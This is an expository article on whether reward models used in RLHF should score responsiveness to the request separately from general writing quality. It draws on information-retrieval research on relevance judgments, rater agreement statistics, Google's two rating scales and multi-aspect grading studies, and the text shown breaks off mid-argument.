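# Should reward models score responsiveness to the request separately from general response quality?

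## What a reward model learns, and what "responsive" and "well written" mean

Developers tune chatbots partly on human preferences, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A reward model normally gives each answer a single score. It could give two, one for how far the answer did what the user asked and one for how well it is written. Whether two scores would be better depends first on what goes into a rater's choice.

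Suppose a user asks, "How long should I boil an egg straight from the fridge if I want a runny yolk?" One answer is just, "About six minutes from when it goes into boiling water, then cool it under the tap." The other is a short, well-written guide. It explains why the white sets before the yolk, gives a table of times for soft, medium and hard eggs, and ends with a trick for peeling, but all its times are for eggs at room temperature.

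A rater who picks the first answer has probably noticed the fridge. A rater who picks the second may have missed it, may have noticed it and decided that a clear table was worth a small error in the timing, or may prefer answers with tables. In all three of these cases the dataset records the same preference for the guide, so nobody reading the label later can tell which reason the rater had.

### From choices to a score

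Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's choices between answers and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, they sample answers from the language model, now called the policy, score each one with the reward model, and adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. The last step usually includes a penalty for drifting too far from the model that training started with. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) includes this penalty in the policy's objective.

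RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers also train on the result. Lambert describes preference tuning, by contrast, as largely about style and human preferences that are hard to quantify. If that is right, developers use preference labels at the stage where they most expect to shape how answers read, and any information in those labels about whether an answer did what the user asked is mixed with information about style and other preferences.

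The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. The standard way to fit it comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. Each item has a hidden strength p, greater than zero, and a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r, where the score r can be any number, and dividing through gives

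P(A preferred to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the model to make this loss small, on average, over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Training to reduce this loss therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, most strongly when the model had scored the rejected answer higher.

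The formula uses only the difference between the scores, called the reward gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves that adding a constant to every score for a given prompt does not change the formula's output, even if the constant differs between prompts. An answer about eggs and a sonnet that both score 4 are therefore not necessarily equally good.

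The formula also has no place for the cause of a gap. Suppose, for simplicity, that a score is the sum of a part that depends on prompt and answer together, a(x, y), and a part that stays the same whatever the prompt, b(y), the prompt-free reward. The gap between answers A and B is then

[a(x, A) − a(x, B)] + [b(A) − b(B)].

Suppose A is the six-minute answer and leads by 1 overall. It could be 3 ahead on the first part and 2 behind on the second, 1 ahead on the first and level on the second, or 1 behind on the first and 2 ahead on the second. Every split gives the same 73% chance of winning and the same loss of 0.31, so the label provides no basis for favouring one over another.

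A reward model can learn more about responsiveness and polish from many labels than from one. It can learn that polish counts if polished answers beat plain ones when both do what the user asked, and that responsiveness also matters if polished answers lose whenever they miss the request. How well it separates the two depends on which pairs the raters saw, and an ordinary preference dataset has no field that distinguishes these kinds of pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this "scalar collapse", lists it among the known limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models, and gives separate scores for helpfulness, safety and accuracy as one of the remedies. That common division differs from the one at issue here, since "helpfulness" can cover both doing the task and doing it gracefully.

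Any scheme can also recover only so much from a hurried judgment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters work under instructions, time pressure and ambiguity, that reasonable raters may disagree, and that some will reward a confident tone in a wrong answer.

### Two qualities and the items between them

Responsiveness is how fully an answer does what the specific request asked. General quality is what makes an answer good for almost any request, such as clear prose, sound organisation and an apt tone. A rough way to tell them apart is to show a rater the answer without the request. She can still see that the guide to boiling eggs is well organised, but not that it overlooked what the request said about the fridge.

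Some items are easy to classify. Completeness belongs with responsiveness, because an answer is complete only relative to what someone asked. The guide is many times longer than the six-minute answer, but only the six-minute answer is complete. Style belongs with general quality unless the user asks for a particular style, in which case it belongs with responsiveness. For example, a limerick that doesn't rhyme is not responsive to a request for a limerick.

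Length bears on both responsiveness and general quality, since the right length depends on the request and padding is a fault almost anywhere. Reward models still tend to favour longer answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* plausibly attributes this to longer answers being more likely to contain what the rater wanted. A reward model that learns to treat length as a rough sign of responsiveness can therefore end up rewarding padding.

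Factual correctness is harder to classify. A rater could check whether "Egg white sets at a lower temperature than yolk" is true without seeing the request. But "twelve minutes" is a wrong answer to this request and a good one to a request about hard-boiled eggs. Correctness therefore seems to be part of general quality when it means truth in general, and part of responsiveness when it means the right answer to the question. A user who asks for a short story may want neither kind. Correctness fits both categories well enough that there is a case for rating it separately.

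Here the prompt is the text given to the model and the request is what the user wants by it, so a responsive answer addresses what the user means. This raises the question of who decides what the user means. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, in October 2026. The post announcing the change, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that instructions are ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, but that OpenAI also wants models to go beyond interpreting the specific instructions they receive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the new text that criticizes a model for following instructions only literally or for chasing immediate approval, and equally criticizes one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A rater who scores responsiveness can make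 similar mistakes, penalizing a useful answer because she reads the prompt too literally or excusing almost any answer because she reads it too freely.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, in the same revision, OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed style rules so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Finding the right tone then depends partly on correctly judging what the user wants, so some of style becomes part of responding to the request.

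The boundary between responsiveness and general quality is disputed, mainly because a request can itself set the standard of quality. Someone who asks for a moving wedding toast, or for a paragraph to read more clearly, has asked for good writing, so an answer cannot be responsive without it. A critic could add that every request implicitly asks for clear prose, which would make general quality part of responsiveness. That is a fair philosophical point, but in practice the two still behave differently when the request changes. If the guide to boiling eggs is paired with a question about tax, it is still well organised but no longer responsive at all. The distinction is much less useful for the wedding toast, and a scheme with two scores would have to accept that they overlap there.

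### Relevance in information retrieval

People who evaluate search systems met a version of this problem in the 1960s. The Cranfield experiments in England set the pattern for test collections that TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, still follows. Such a collection has a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of queries, and assessors' judgments, either yes-or-no or graded, of which documents are relevant to which query. A search system runs the queries and scores well if it puts the relevant documents near the top.

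Assessors in this tradition mainly judge topicality, which is whether a document is about the subject of the query. Topicality is a looser standard than responsiveness. The guide to boiling eggs is entirely on topic, so an assessor looking for documents about boiled eggs would be right to mark it relevant.

Information scientists doubted from early on that relevance depended only on topic. Mizzaro's *Relevance* (1997), a history covering about 160 papers, treats agreement among judges and users' criteria beyond topic as separate themes. Saracevic's *Relevance reconsidered* (1996) distinguished four frameworks for relevance (systems, communication, situational and psychological) and proposed a fifth, interactive one. The differences matter to anyone writing instructions for raters, because relevance on a systems view is a match between query and document, while on a situational view it is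 usefulness for what the person is trying to do.

In the 1990s Linda Schamber, Carol Barry and others asked people with real information needs why they kept some documents and dropped others. People in such studies gave many reasons besides topic. *Modelling Dynamic Interactions Between Relevance Dimensions* (Uprety, Dehdashti and colleagues, 2019) mentions depth, accuracy, presentation quality, currency and reliability among scores of criteria that users gave, and notes that one of the earliest investigations had already counted 38 variables affecting judgments of relevance. Some of these, such as presentation quality, look like general quality. Others depend on the user's task. In an example from *Modeling Multidimensional User Relevance in IR using Vector Spaces* (Uprety, Su and colleagues, 2018), a person applying for a visa wants a reliable page, but the same person booking a flight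 may just go to a favourite website.

So "relevant" in search has meant anything from "on the subject" to "what I needed", and the broader meaning covers much of what a preference label covers. Researchers who review this literature are cautious about the findings on users. Saracevic (2007), for example, asks readers of *Relevance* to treat his summaries of the research mainly as hypotheses.

### Halo effects and measures of agreement

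A rater asked for two scores may not make two separate judgments. The halo effect is the tendency of one strong impression to influence a rater's judgments of other qualities. A rater impressed by the table of egg times may also give the guide a high mark for answering the question. Question order can have a related effect. Uprety and colleagues cite a study in which people judged a document's reliability differently when they were first asked about its understandability. A halo is hard to diagnose because the two scores can also rise together when the rater judges each quality accurately, since a writer who takes care over the prose may well have taken care over the question.

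Researchers measure agreement between raters in several ways, and the figures are not interchangeable. Suppose two raters judge the same 100 documents. Each marks 20 as relevant, and 12 documents are on both lists.

- Overlap is the number of documents that both marked relevant, divided by the number that at least one did: 12 / 28, or 0.43.
- Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. It is (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of cases on which the raters agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. These two agree on 84 documents out of 100, counting the 72 that both rejected. Chance alone would give 68, so kappa is 0.16 / 0.32, or 0.5.
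- Rank correlation compares two orderings. Kendall's version takes the pairs that both orderings put the same way round, subtracts the pairs they put opposite ways, and divides by the number of pairs. Two rankings of five search systems that differ by one swap of neighbours score (9 − 1) / 10, or 0.8.

The same assessors' agreement is thus 84%, 0.43 or 0.5, depending on the measure. Rank correlation measures whether two people's judgments put the search systems in the same order, which can happen even when they disagree about many documents. For preference labels, where each answer wins about half the time, chance agreement is near 50%, so two raters who agree on three pairs in four have a kappa of about 0.5.

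### Where the analogy with search is weak

The documents in a test collection were written before the query and for other purposes, so many are plainly off topic, and assessors spend much of their effort separating them from the on-topic ones. A language model writes its answer for the prompt, so nearly every answer a rater sees will be on topic. Two answers are more likely to differ because one misses a detail, like the fridge, or is better written. How well assessors agree on topicality may therefore be weak evidence of how well they would agree on responsiveness.

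The larger difference is how the judgments are used. In a Cranfield-style test, they measure systems that already exist, so if an assessor slightly overrates polished documents, the comparison between two systems may be slightly wrong. Web publishers do write pages to rank well in search engines, but the test collection itself stays fixed. In RLHF, the judgments become the training target. The policy produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training favours whatever raises the score. Slightly overrating polish can therefore lead to a large and lasting change in how the policy writes. The penalty for drifting from the starting model limits the total change, but it applies to gains in responsiveness as well as gains in polish.

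## Repeated relevance judgments at TREC

The first recorded test of search systems, in the early 1950s, ended because assessors disagreed. Two groups with rival indexing methods searched the same 15,000 documents for 98 requests, and each group judged the results for itself. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) reports that their rate of agreement was only 31%, even after each had reconsidered the other's choices. Later organisers mostly avoided this problem by giving each query to a single assessor. This prevents disputes but doesn't show whether another assessor's labels would have put a different system first.

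Lesk and Salton (1968), in *Relevance Assessments and Retrieval System Evaluation*, were among the first to check whether disagreements between assessors change how search techniques rank. Eight people wrote 48 queries for a collection of 1,268 abstracts in library and information science, and judged the abstracts against their own queries. Each then judged the abstracts against six queries that somebody else had written. Agreement between the two sets of judgments was only 30%. Lesk and Salton scored three search techniques against four sets of relevant abstracts: the query author's list, the second assessor's list, the abstracts on both lists, and the abstracts on either. The techniques ranked in the same order with all four.

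Burgin (1992) used 100 queries about cystic fibrosis and four sets of judgments, which came from the queries' authors, other researchers, postdoctoral fellows and a medical bibliographer. Saracevic puts the agreement between the sets at 40%. Burgin compared six ways of representing the documents and found no noticeable difference between the four sets in performance averaged over all the queries, but he found many noticeable differences on individual queries.

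### Voorhees's experiments

Ellen Voorhees of NIST, the US standards institute that runs TREC, repeated the test with many more systems. She reported the results first in a shorter conference paper (Voorhees, 1998) and then in a journal article, *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000).

TREC calls a query and its written explanation a topic. At TREC-4, each topic's author judged a pool of documents, which NIST made by merging the top 100 results from each participating system. For the experiment, two more assessors per topic judged part of its pool. They saw up to 200 documents that the author had marked relevant and 200 that the author had marked not relevant, and gave each a yes or no. NIST's *Experiment 1*, a slide from a talk on the study, lists 14 assessors in all. Voorhees dropped one of the 49 topics because one of the new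 assessors found nothing relevant to it.

The overlap with the author's list was 0.42 for one group of new assessors and 0.49 for the other. Both figures are probably too high for the full pool. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a reanalysis of the same data, notes that the samples held about 91% of the documents the authors had accepted but only 14% of those they had rejected. The new assessors therefore had few chances to accept a document the author had rejected. When the results are extrapolated to the full pool, the overlaps fall to about 0.30 and 0.35, and raw agreement is about 90%, nearly all of it on documents that both assessors rejected.

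With three assessors for each of 48 topics, there are 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, ways to pick one assessor per topic. Each gives a complete set of labels that TREC might have used. Voorhees ranked 33 systems by mean average precision under many of these sets, and also under the documents that all assessors judged relevant and the documents that any of them did. Mean average precision is higher the nearer a system puts relevant documents to the top of its list, averaged over topics. The NIST slide *Consistency* gives the mean Kendall correlation between the resulting rankings as 0.938, which means that on average about 16 of the 528 pairs of systems, or 3%, were ordered differently.

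A second experiment used assessors from outside NIST. A team at the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents while preparing its own entry for TREC-6. The overlap between its judgments and the official ones was 0.33, and the ranking of 74 systems was again stable.

The scores changed a good deal. Voorhees accepts this in her lecture slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, and says that an absolute score has no meaning. In her view, differences between assessors matter only if they change the comparison between systems.

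### Why rankings survive disagreement

This is partly because a lenient assessor is lenient toward all the systems. If she accepts twice as many documents as her colleague, most systems' scores change together, and the gaps between them change much less.

Averaging over topics cancels much of the remaining effect. Suppose that changing the assessor on one topic typically shifts the gap between two systems by 0.10, in either direction. If the shifts on different topics are independent, the gap between the systems' averages over 48 topics typically shifts by 0.10 / √48, or about 0.014. A change of assessors will then rarely reverse the ranking of two systems whose averages are 0.05 apart, but will often do so if they are only 0.01 apart.

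Saracevic thinks that averaging may explain the whole finding, and some of the exceptions he lists fit that view. In a 1996 study by Wallis and Thom, assessors agreed 48% of the time, somewhat more than Lesk and Salton's had, but two search techniques ranked differently under different sets of labels. The study had only seven queries, and the two techniques scored close together. Voorhees herself found in 2001 that the order of systems changed when she counted only highly relevant pages. That exception makes it harder to apply the TREC result to chatbots, because a rater comparing two chatbot answers is usually choosing between two that are on topic.

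The averaging argument also holds only if the errors are unrelated to the systems. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* compares two kinds of simulated assessor. One kind changed the original labels at a fixed rate, and the other at a rate that depended on how highly the search systems had ranked the document. The rank-dependent simulations produced system scores closer to those from real second assessors, but less stable system rankings. The paper hypothesizes that, because a document's rank depends on the systems, errors that depend on rank can favour a group of similar systems.

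### The 2025 repetition

Voorhees's assessors read news articles and had a written narrative for each topic that described what should count as relevant. Many newer collections have short passages and no narratives. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) repeated her experiment on one of these, TREC Deep Learning 2019. It has 43 short web-search queries, and its assessors gave each passage one of four grades, from non-relevant to perfectly relevant.

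Eight information retrieval academics did the new judging, with two assigned to each query. They judged every passage that the original assessor had graded above non-relevant and a sample of those graded non-relevant, about 1,125 passages each. They knew that someone had already graded the passages but not what the grades were. They had to use a particular search engine to read up on unfamiliar subjects, so that they would not accidentally find the published labels.

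Parry and colleagues report an overlap of 0.15 for their study and 0.36 for Voorhees's. Most of the difference comes from the 2025 study's four-grade scale, on which two assessors disagree if one chooses "highly relevant" and the other "perfectly relevant". When the four grades are reduced to two, the overlap in the 2025 study is between 0.45 and 0.48, roughly what Voorhees found. On the same two-way labels, Cohen's kappa was about 0.3 between the original assessors and the new ones. It was somewhat higher between the two new assessors of a query, from 0.34 to 0.47, perhaps because they had similar backgrounds and worked under the same instructions.

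The missing narratives seem to have mattered too. Parry and colleagues asked each assessor to write down what they thought the user wanted. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one assessor imagined a patient's sibling who was worried about the future. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted only the specific types, and this assessor rejected nearly every passage. Agreement on that query was close to chance. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assessors thought the user wanted a distance or a travel time, but one gave some credit to a passage that only placed the airport near Paris and the other gave none.

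A chatbot prompt usually comes without a narrative as well, so a rater who scores responsiveness has similar freedom to imagine the user. Adding a narrative may not be enough to make raters agree. When Parry and colleagues supplied fixed narratives for three of the queries, agreement still depended heavily on the query, and they concluded from this small sample that the ambiguity of the query's own wording was the largest factor.

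The systems nevertheless kept nearly the same order. The measure this time was nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which adds up the grades of the first ten results, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides by the total for the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. Rankings from sampled combinations of old and new labels had a mean Kendall correlation of 0.897 with the official ranking, and the ranking from the new assessors' labels alone had a correlation of 0.879. About one pair of systems in twenty changed places, slightly more than in Voorhees's first experiment, but the result supports the same conclusion.

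### Errors that raters share

The same reasoning applies to several raters judging one pair of answers. Suppose that five raters each pick the more responsive answer 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837.

So the majority is right about 84% of the time, and with nine raters the figure is 90%.

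Now suppose all the raters lean towards the better-written answer. In three quarters of the pairs, the better-written answer is also the more responsive one, and each rater picks it 80% of the time. In the remaining quarter, the better-written answer is the less responsive one, like the guide to boiling eggs, and each rater picks the more responsive answer only 40% of the time. Overall, each rater is still right 70% of the time.

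| Share of choices that are right | Better-written answer is more responsive (75% of pairs) | Better-written answer is less responsive (25% of pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Majority of five | 94% | 32% | 79% |
| Majority of a very large number | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | about 75% |

Adding raters makes the judgments more accurate only when the raters' shared bias favors the correct answer, and otherwise makes them less accurate. With enough raters, nearly every remaining error is a case where they chose a well-written response over one that better addressed the request.

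Agreement statistics would not reveal the problem. Two independent raters who are each right 70% of the time agree on 58% of pairs (0.7² + 0.3²), while two of the leaning raters agree on 64%. A developer who compared the groups by agreement alone would choose the leaning raters, although their majority votes are less accurate.

Search researchers have faced the same difficulty. *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) examines what happens when some assessors make large, systematic errors. It found that averages were robust, but that the errors could have a large effect on the ranking of systems. Simulated assessors who were too generous disrupted the ranking, while those who were too strict left it stable.

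*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports that four small open language models, used as assessors on the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning collections, tended to grade documents higher than human assessors did. The same tendency can affect every answer from one such model, so asking it five times is not like asking five people. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that differences between assessors have a structure, which researchers should study because averaging may not remove it. It also notes that similar levels of agreement can go with quite different rankings of systems.

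Voorhees took a similar view of bias in choosing which documents to judge. In her slides, she calls it "much worse than incompleteness" and prefers a small, fair set of judgments to a larger one that may be biased. The table above suggests the same preference for choosing raters.

### From ranking systems to training a reward model

Some of the reassurance from TREC carries over to reward models. A reward model may have only one label for each pair of answers, but it learns from many similar pairs, and independent mistakes partly cancel across them. If raters choose the more responsive answer 70% of the time, the best-fitting reward gap under the Bradley–Terry formula is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85 in that answer's favour. Random mistakes shrink the gap, but the more responsive answer still scores higher. If raters choose it only 40% of the time, as in the difficult quarter of pairs above, the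 best-fitting gap is −0.41. The polished but less responsive answer then scores higher, and collecting more labels from the same kind of rater will not change that.

TREC's result also concerns which system does better on average over dozens of topics, a much coarser comparison than RLHF needs. In RLHF, a reward model has to rank individual answers to a single prompt correctly, because training acts on those scores. The nearest equivalent in search is ranking systems on a single query, where Burgin found many differences between assessors.

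Another difference is that Voorhees's experiments used results submitted before the official assessors made their judgments, so nobody could have tuned those runs to the official labels. The Deep Learning 2019 labels had been public for years when Parry and colleagues began, and researchers had repeatedly used them to decide which designs worked. The labels can influence a search model even if it never trains on them, because its developers may keep the design that scores best on them or train it to imitate an older model that they chose for its score.

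Parry and colleagues estimated how much room for real improvement was left by treating their own assessors as a search system. They ranked each query's passages by the average of the two new grades and scored the ranking against the original labels. It reached an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The leading automatic systems were already between 0.78 and 0.80, too close to tell apart from the human assessors. Parry and colleagues suggest that a system scoring above 0.81 might be fitting the original assessors' particular opinions, though they knew of none that did. But 0.81 is probably not a strict ceiling, because the average of ten people might well predict the original assessor better than the average of two, without fitting anyone's particular opinions.

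Some modern systems did rank lower under the new labels. Runs in which GPT-4o reordered the results of BM25, an older keyword method, fell significantly in rank. Models that compare the candidate passages with one another before ranking them generally fell too, while many keyword systems barely changed rank. This pattern is consistent with the newer systems having come to suit one set of assessors, but it doesn't prove it. Parry and colleagues think the most likely cause of GPT-4o's fall is its sensitivity to the order in which it receives the passages. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on a large language model's rankings in a way meant to reduce that sensitivity, often rose.

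The evidence for overfitting is therefore suggestive, and it comes from fairly weak optimisation pressure. Search researchers checked a score, changed a design and checked again, whereas RLHF trains the policy directly to raise the score.

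## Search engines that ask raters for more than one judgment

TREC assessors give each document a single grade, so nobody can tell afterwards whether a well-written page got its grade for answering the query. Google asks its raters for two ratings. Needs Met measures how well a search result serves the person who typed the query, and Page Quality measures the quality of the page regardless of the query. This comes close to scoring responsiveness and general quality separately, and Google has published the full instructions since 2015.

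### Google's two scales

The instructions fill a 182-page manual, Google's *General Guidelines* (2025). Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, reports that the September 2025 edition was still current in October 2026. Google counted about 16,000 raters in 2023, all working for outside companies. They have to study the manual and take a test on it before they start.

Google combines the ratings for each query, and then across a sample of queries, into a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction. No single rating moves a page up or down. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, estimated in court that losing the whole of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. Used this way, the ratings measure search systems, much as they do at TREC. But Rijo adds that, according to court records, some of Google's systems also learn from the ratings,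 which makes the ratings more like preference labels.

Needs Met has five main grades.

| Grade | When a rater should give it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The query has one clear and specific target, and this result would completely satisfy almost everyone who typed it |
| Highly Meets | The result is very helpful for a reasonable reading of the query |
| Moderately Meets | The result is helpful for a reasonable reading |
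| Slightly Meets | The result is less helpful for a reasonable reading, or helpful for an unlikely one |
| Fails to Meet | The result is useless to almost everyone, for example because it is off topic |

Most queries cannot have a Fully Meets result. People who type "knitting" might want patterns, videos or instructions, and no single page would satisfy all of them.

Page Quality runs from Lowest through Low, Medium and High to Highest, with a half-step between each. The rater first identifies the page's purpose, and rates the page Lowest if that purpose is harmful or deceptive. Otherwise she judges how well the page achieves its purpose, considering the effort, originality, skill and accuracy of the main content, and how much she can trust the site and the author. She must also research the site's reputation elsewhere on the web. Google sets a higher standard for pages on subjects such as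 health and money.

Page Quality therefore covers more than clear prose and sound organisation. A beautifully written page from a fraudulent shop should get the lowest grade. The standard also varies with the page's purpose, so a humour page can be as good of its kind as an encyclopedia entry. A web page has a purpose before anybody searches for it, but a chatbot's answer gets its purpose from the request, so a rater who didn't see the request would have to guess what the answer was for. She would guess correctly for the guide to boiling eggs, but she might not know whether three paragraphs of cheerful prose were an advertisement or a parody of one.

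### How the two ratings affect each other

Google tells raters to consider both the query and the result when rating Needs Met, but to ignore the query when rating Page Quality. The manual's examples show that the two ratings can differ widely. For the query "starting jets quarterback 2001", one result leads to a trustworthy site about American football, but the page is rated Fails to Meet because it doesn't contain the player's name. A page about the 2004 Australian Open gets the same rating when the user asked about 2008.

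An assessor at TREC might have accepted both pages as on topic. Google is stricter and doesn't allow a rating of even Slightly Meets if a page lacks a specific piece of information the user wants or misses a key aspect of the query. By that rule, the guide to boiling eggs might fail as well, because it has no times for eggs from the fridge. A lenient rater could call its times for room-temperature eggs a near miss, since Google gives Slightly Meets to a page that answers a question about Novak Djokovic's fastest serve with only "over 200 km/h". Google's manual reduces this sort of disagreement but clearly doesn't eliminate it.

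The manual's two ratings differ most for the query "how many octaves on a guitar". The box at the top of the search results gives the number for a piano and links to a good page about pianos. Google's example ratings are Fails to Meet for Needs Met and between Medium+ and High for Page Quality. But Needs Met applies here to what the box shows, while Page Quality always applies to the linked page, so text that appears only in a results box gets no quality rating of its own. That omission matters more now that the box may hold a summary written by AI. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* describes new examples of these summaries in the September 2025 edition. With a chatbot, the rater would have to make both judgments about the same text, which is probably harder.

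Google also lets quality affect the Needs Met rating. A page that is untrustworthy, inaccurate or out of date cannot get Highly Meets, and gibberish or a scam should get Fails to Meet. In one example, an article returned for the query "symptoms of dehydration" is on the right subject, but Google treats it as unhelpful because its author shows no medical expertise and the information may mislead people. The exception is when the user clearly wants a particular website, which then gets Fully Meets however bad it is.

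Some of these cases would lower a responsiveness score under any sensible definition. A wrong phone number, for example, does not answer a user who asks for Air Canada's number. The dehydration article is less clear, because a rater may mark it down for lack of information about its author. A developer who wanted two independent measures would leave the author's credentials out of Needs Met, but one who wanted to use Needs Met by itself would keep them in, since nobody should act on medical advice merely because it addresses the question. Google has in effect included in Needs Met part of a rule for combining the two ratings.

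Presentation also affects the Needs Met rating. When someone asks which country Mount Fuji is in, a box that displays the answer prominently gets Fully Meets, while a page that includes the answer among many other facts about the mountain gets Highly Meets. When someone asks which county Monmouth, Illinois, is in, a page that mentions the answer only in passing gets Slightly Meets. This kind of presentation seems to belong with responsiveness, because the same page could be ideal for a different query. But a rater who likes tidy pages could easily let that preference influence her Needs Met rating. Google even describes many Highly Meets results as easy to understand, insightful or, where the user wants entertainment, enjoyable.

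The rules make the quality and Needs Met ratings correlate somewhat, even when raters are perfectly careful, so a correlation would be poor evidence of a halo effect. To detect a halo effect, a researcher would need pages where the rules don't let quality affect Needs Met, or would need different people to rate the same pages on each scale.

### Six grades for each page

Google publishes its instructions and not its raters' grades, so evidence about how separate grades behave has to come from elsewhere. Golbus, Zitouni and colleagues (2014), in *Contextual and Dimensional Relevance Judgments for Reusable SERP-Level Evaluation*, collected six grades per page for 457 queries from the logs of a large commercial search engine. (A SERP is a search engine results page.) The judges were professionals with extensive training in ordinary relevance grading. They graded each page as bad, fair, good,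 excellent or perfect, both overall and on five aspects:

- topicality, or whether the page seems useful for a likely intent behind the query;
- novelty, or whether it adds anything to a page the user has just read;
- authority, or whether it seems credible enough for the subject;
- freshness, or whether it seems up to date;
- quality, or whether it is well written and well organised.

The last of these is almost the same as general quality. "Topicality" is a misleading name here, because the question about a likely intent covers more than whether the subject matches and is closer to responsiveness.

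Judges could also mark an aspect "not applicable" if it didn't suit the query or if they couldn't tell. Among pages that received an overall grade (most of the others were spam), they graded topicality on 99.4%, quality on 88.7%, and authority on only 68.5%. Without the option, they would have had to grade authority on nearly a third of these pages with no basis for doing so, and might well have copied their overall impression of the page. The option probably reduces this halo effect, although it leaves some aspects ungraded.

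Novelty had the lowest coverage, at 22.7%, because the judge had no earlier page to compare with. When Golbus and colleagues had the judge read one page and then grade another in light of it, novelty coverage rose to 81.8%.

A single judge handled each query, except for a few that several judges graded to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.412 for pages seen alone and 0.367 for pages seen after another. Parry and colleagues found about the same level of agreement between their two new assessors, although they used two grades instead of five. Golbus and colleagues give one average for the study and no breakdown by aspect. A developer deciding between one score and two would want that breakdown, because raters might agree on responsiveness but not on quality, and the two scores would then need different treatment.

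The aspects fell into two groups. Overall grades, topicality and novelty had similar distributions, and so did authority, freshness and quality. This alone is weak evidence, since two aspects can have the same share of "good" grades even if judges gave those grades to different pages. Better evidence comes from how grades changed when the judge had read another page first. Golbus and colleagues compared these changes across aspects with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation between changes in the overall grade and in topicality was 0.61. Correlations were about 0.3 among authority, freshness and quality, and 0.15 to 0.25 between the two groups.

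If the judges had based all six ratings on one overall impression, these correlations would all have been high and roughly equal. So trained people seem able to judge how well a page fits a query separately from how good the page is. The separation is modest, though, and authority, freshness and quality are not much more closely related to one another than to the other ratings.

### When authority predicted the grade better than topicality

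When judges graded pages one at a time, the overall grade had a correlation of 0.923 with topicality, 0.484 with quality and 0.480 with authority. Judges seem to have cared mainly about whether the page served the query and only somewhat about how good it was. Golbus and colleagues conclude that topicality is necessary but not sufficient for a high grade. That may be true, but a correlation can't establish it, because it doesn't distinguish an on-topic page with a low overall grade from an off-topic page with a high one. Judges also entered all six grades on one screen, so a halo effect, in which one grade influences another, may have raised the 0.923 correlation.

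They then tested how well the aspect grades alone could predict the overall grade. They fitted a simple statistical classifier to 90% of the labels and tested it on the rest. It was right 54.9% of the time with topicality alone, 80.5% with authority alone, and 95.7% with both. Adding the other three aspects brought no further gain.

Authority was a much better predictor than topicality in the classifier, although its correlation with the overall grade was about half as strong. The two results come from different sets of pages. The correlations cover only the 18.4% of pages that had a grade for every aspect. Most of the others were probably excluded because they lacked a novelty grade. The classifier used every page, including the spam, and treated "not applicable" as a grade like any other. Golbus and colleagues think authority did so well because the full set contained many poor pages, on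 which a low or missing authority grade almost always went with a low overall grade.

The same pattern appears in a hypothetical set of 100 pages if judges give every page from a poor source a bad overall grade and grade the rest only by how well they fit the query.

| Number of pages | Source | Fit with the query | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Poor | Close | Bad |
| 30 | Poor | Loose | Bad |
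| 20 | Decent | Close | Good |
| 20 | Decent | Loose | Fair |

Someone who knows only the fit should always guess "bad", since bad pages outnumber the others at both levels of fit, and will be right 60 times. Someone who knows only the source will be right about all 60 poor pages and half of the decent ones, for a total of 80. Someone who knows both will be right every time. Among the 40 decent pages, fit alone decides the grade, because all 40 have the same kind of source. A researcher who looked only at those pages would conclude that judges didn't care about sources.

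The gap was smaller in the version where judges had read another page first. Topicality alone was right 57.2% of the time, and authority alone 67.4%.

### How the choice of pairs hides a quality

Statisticians call this problem restriction of range. If a university admits only students with high test scores, the scores will barely predict who does well there, even if they predict it well among all applicants. Similarly, a quality that matters a great deal to raters can have almost no effect on their choices if the items they compare hardly differ in it.

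The effect can be large. Suppose raters always care twice as much about responsiveness as about general quality, so that the advantage they see in one answer over another is

2 × (difference in responsiveness) + (difference in general quality).

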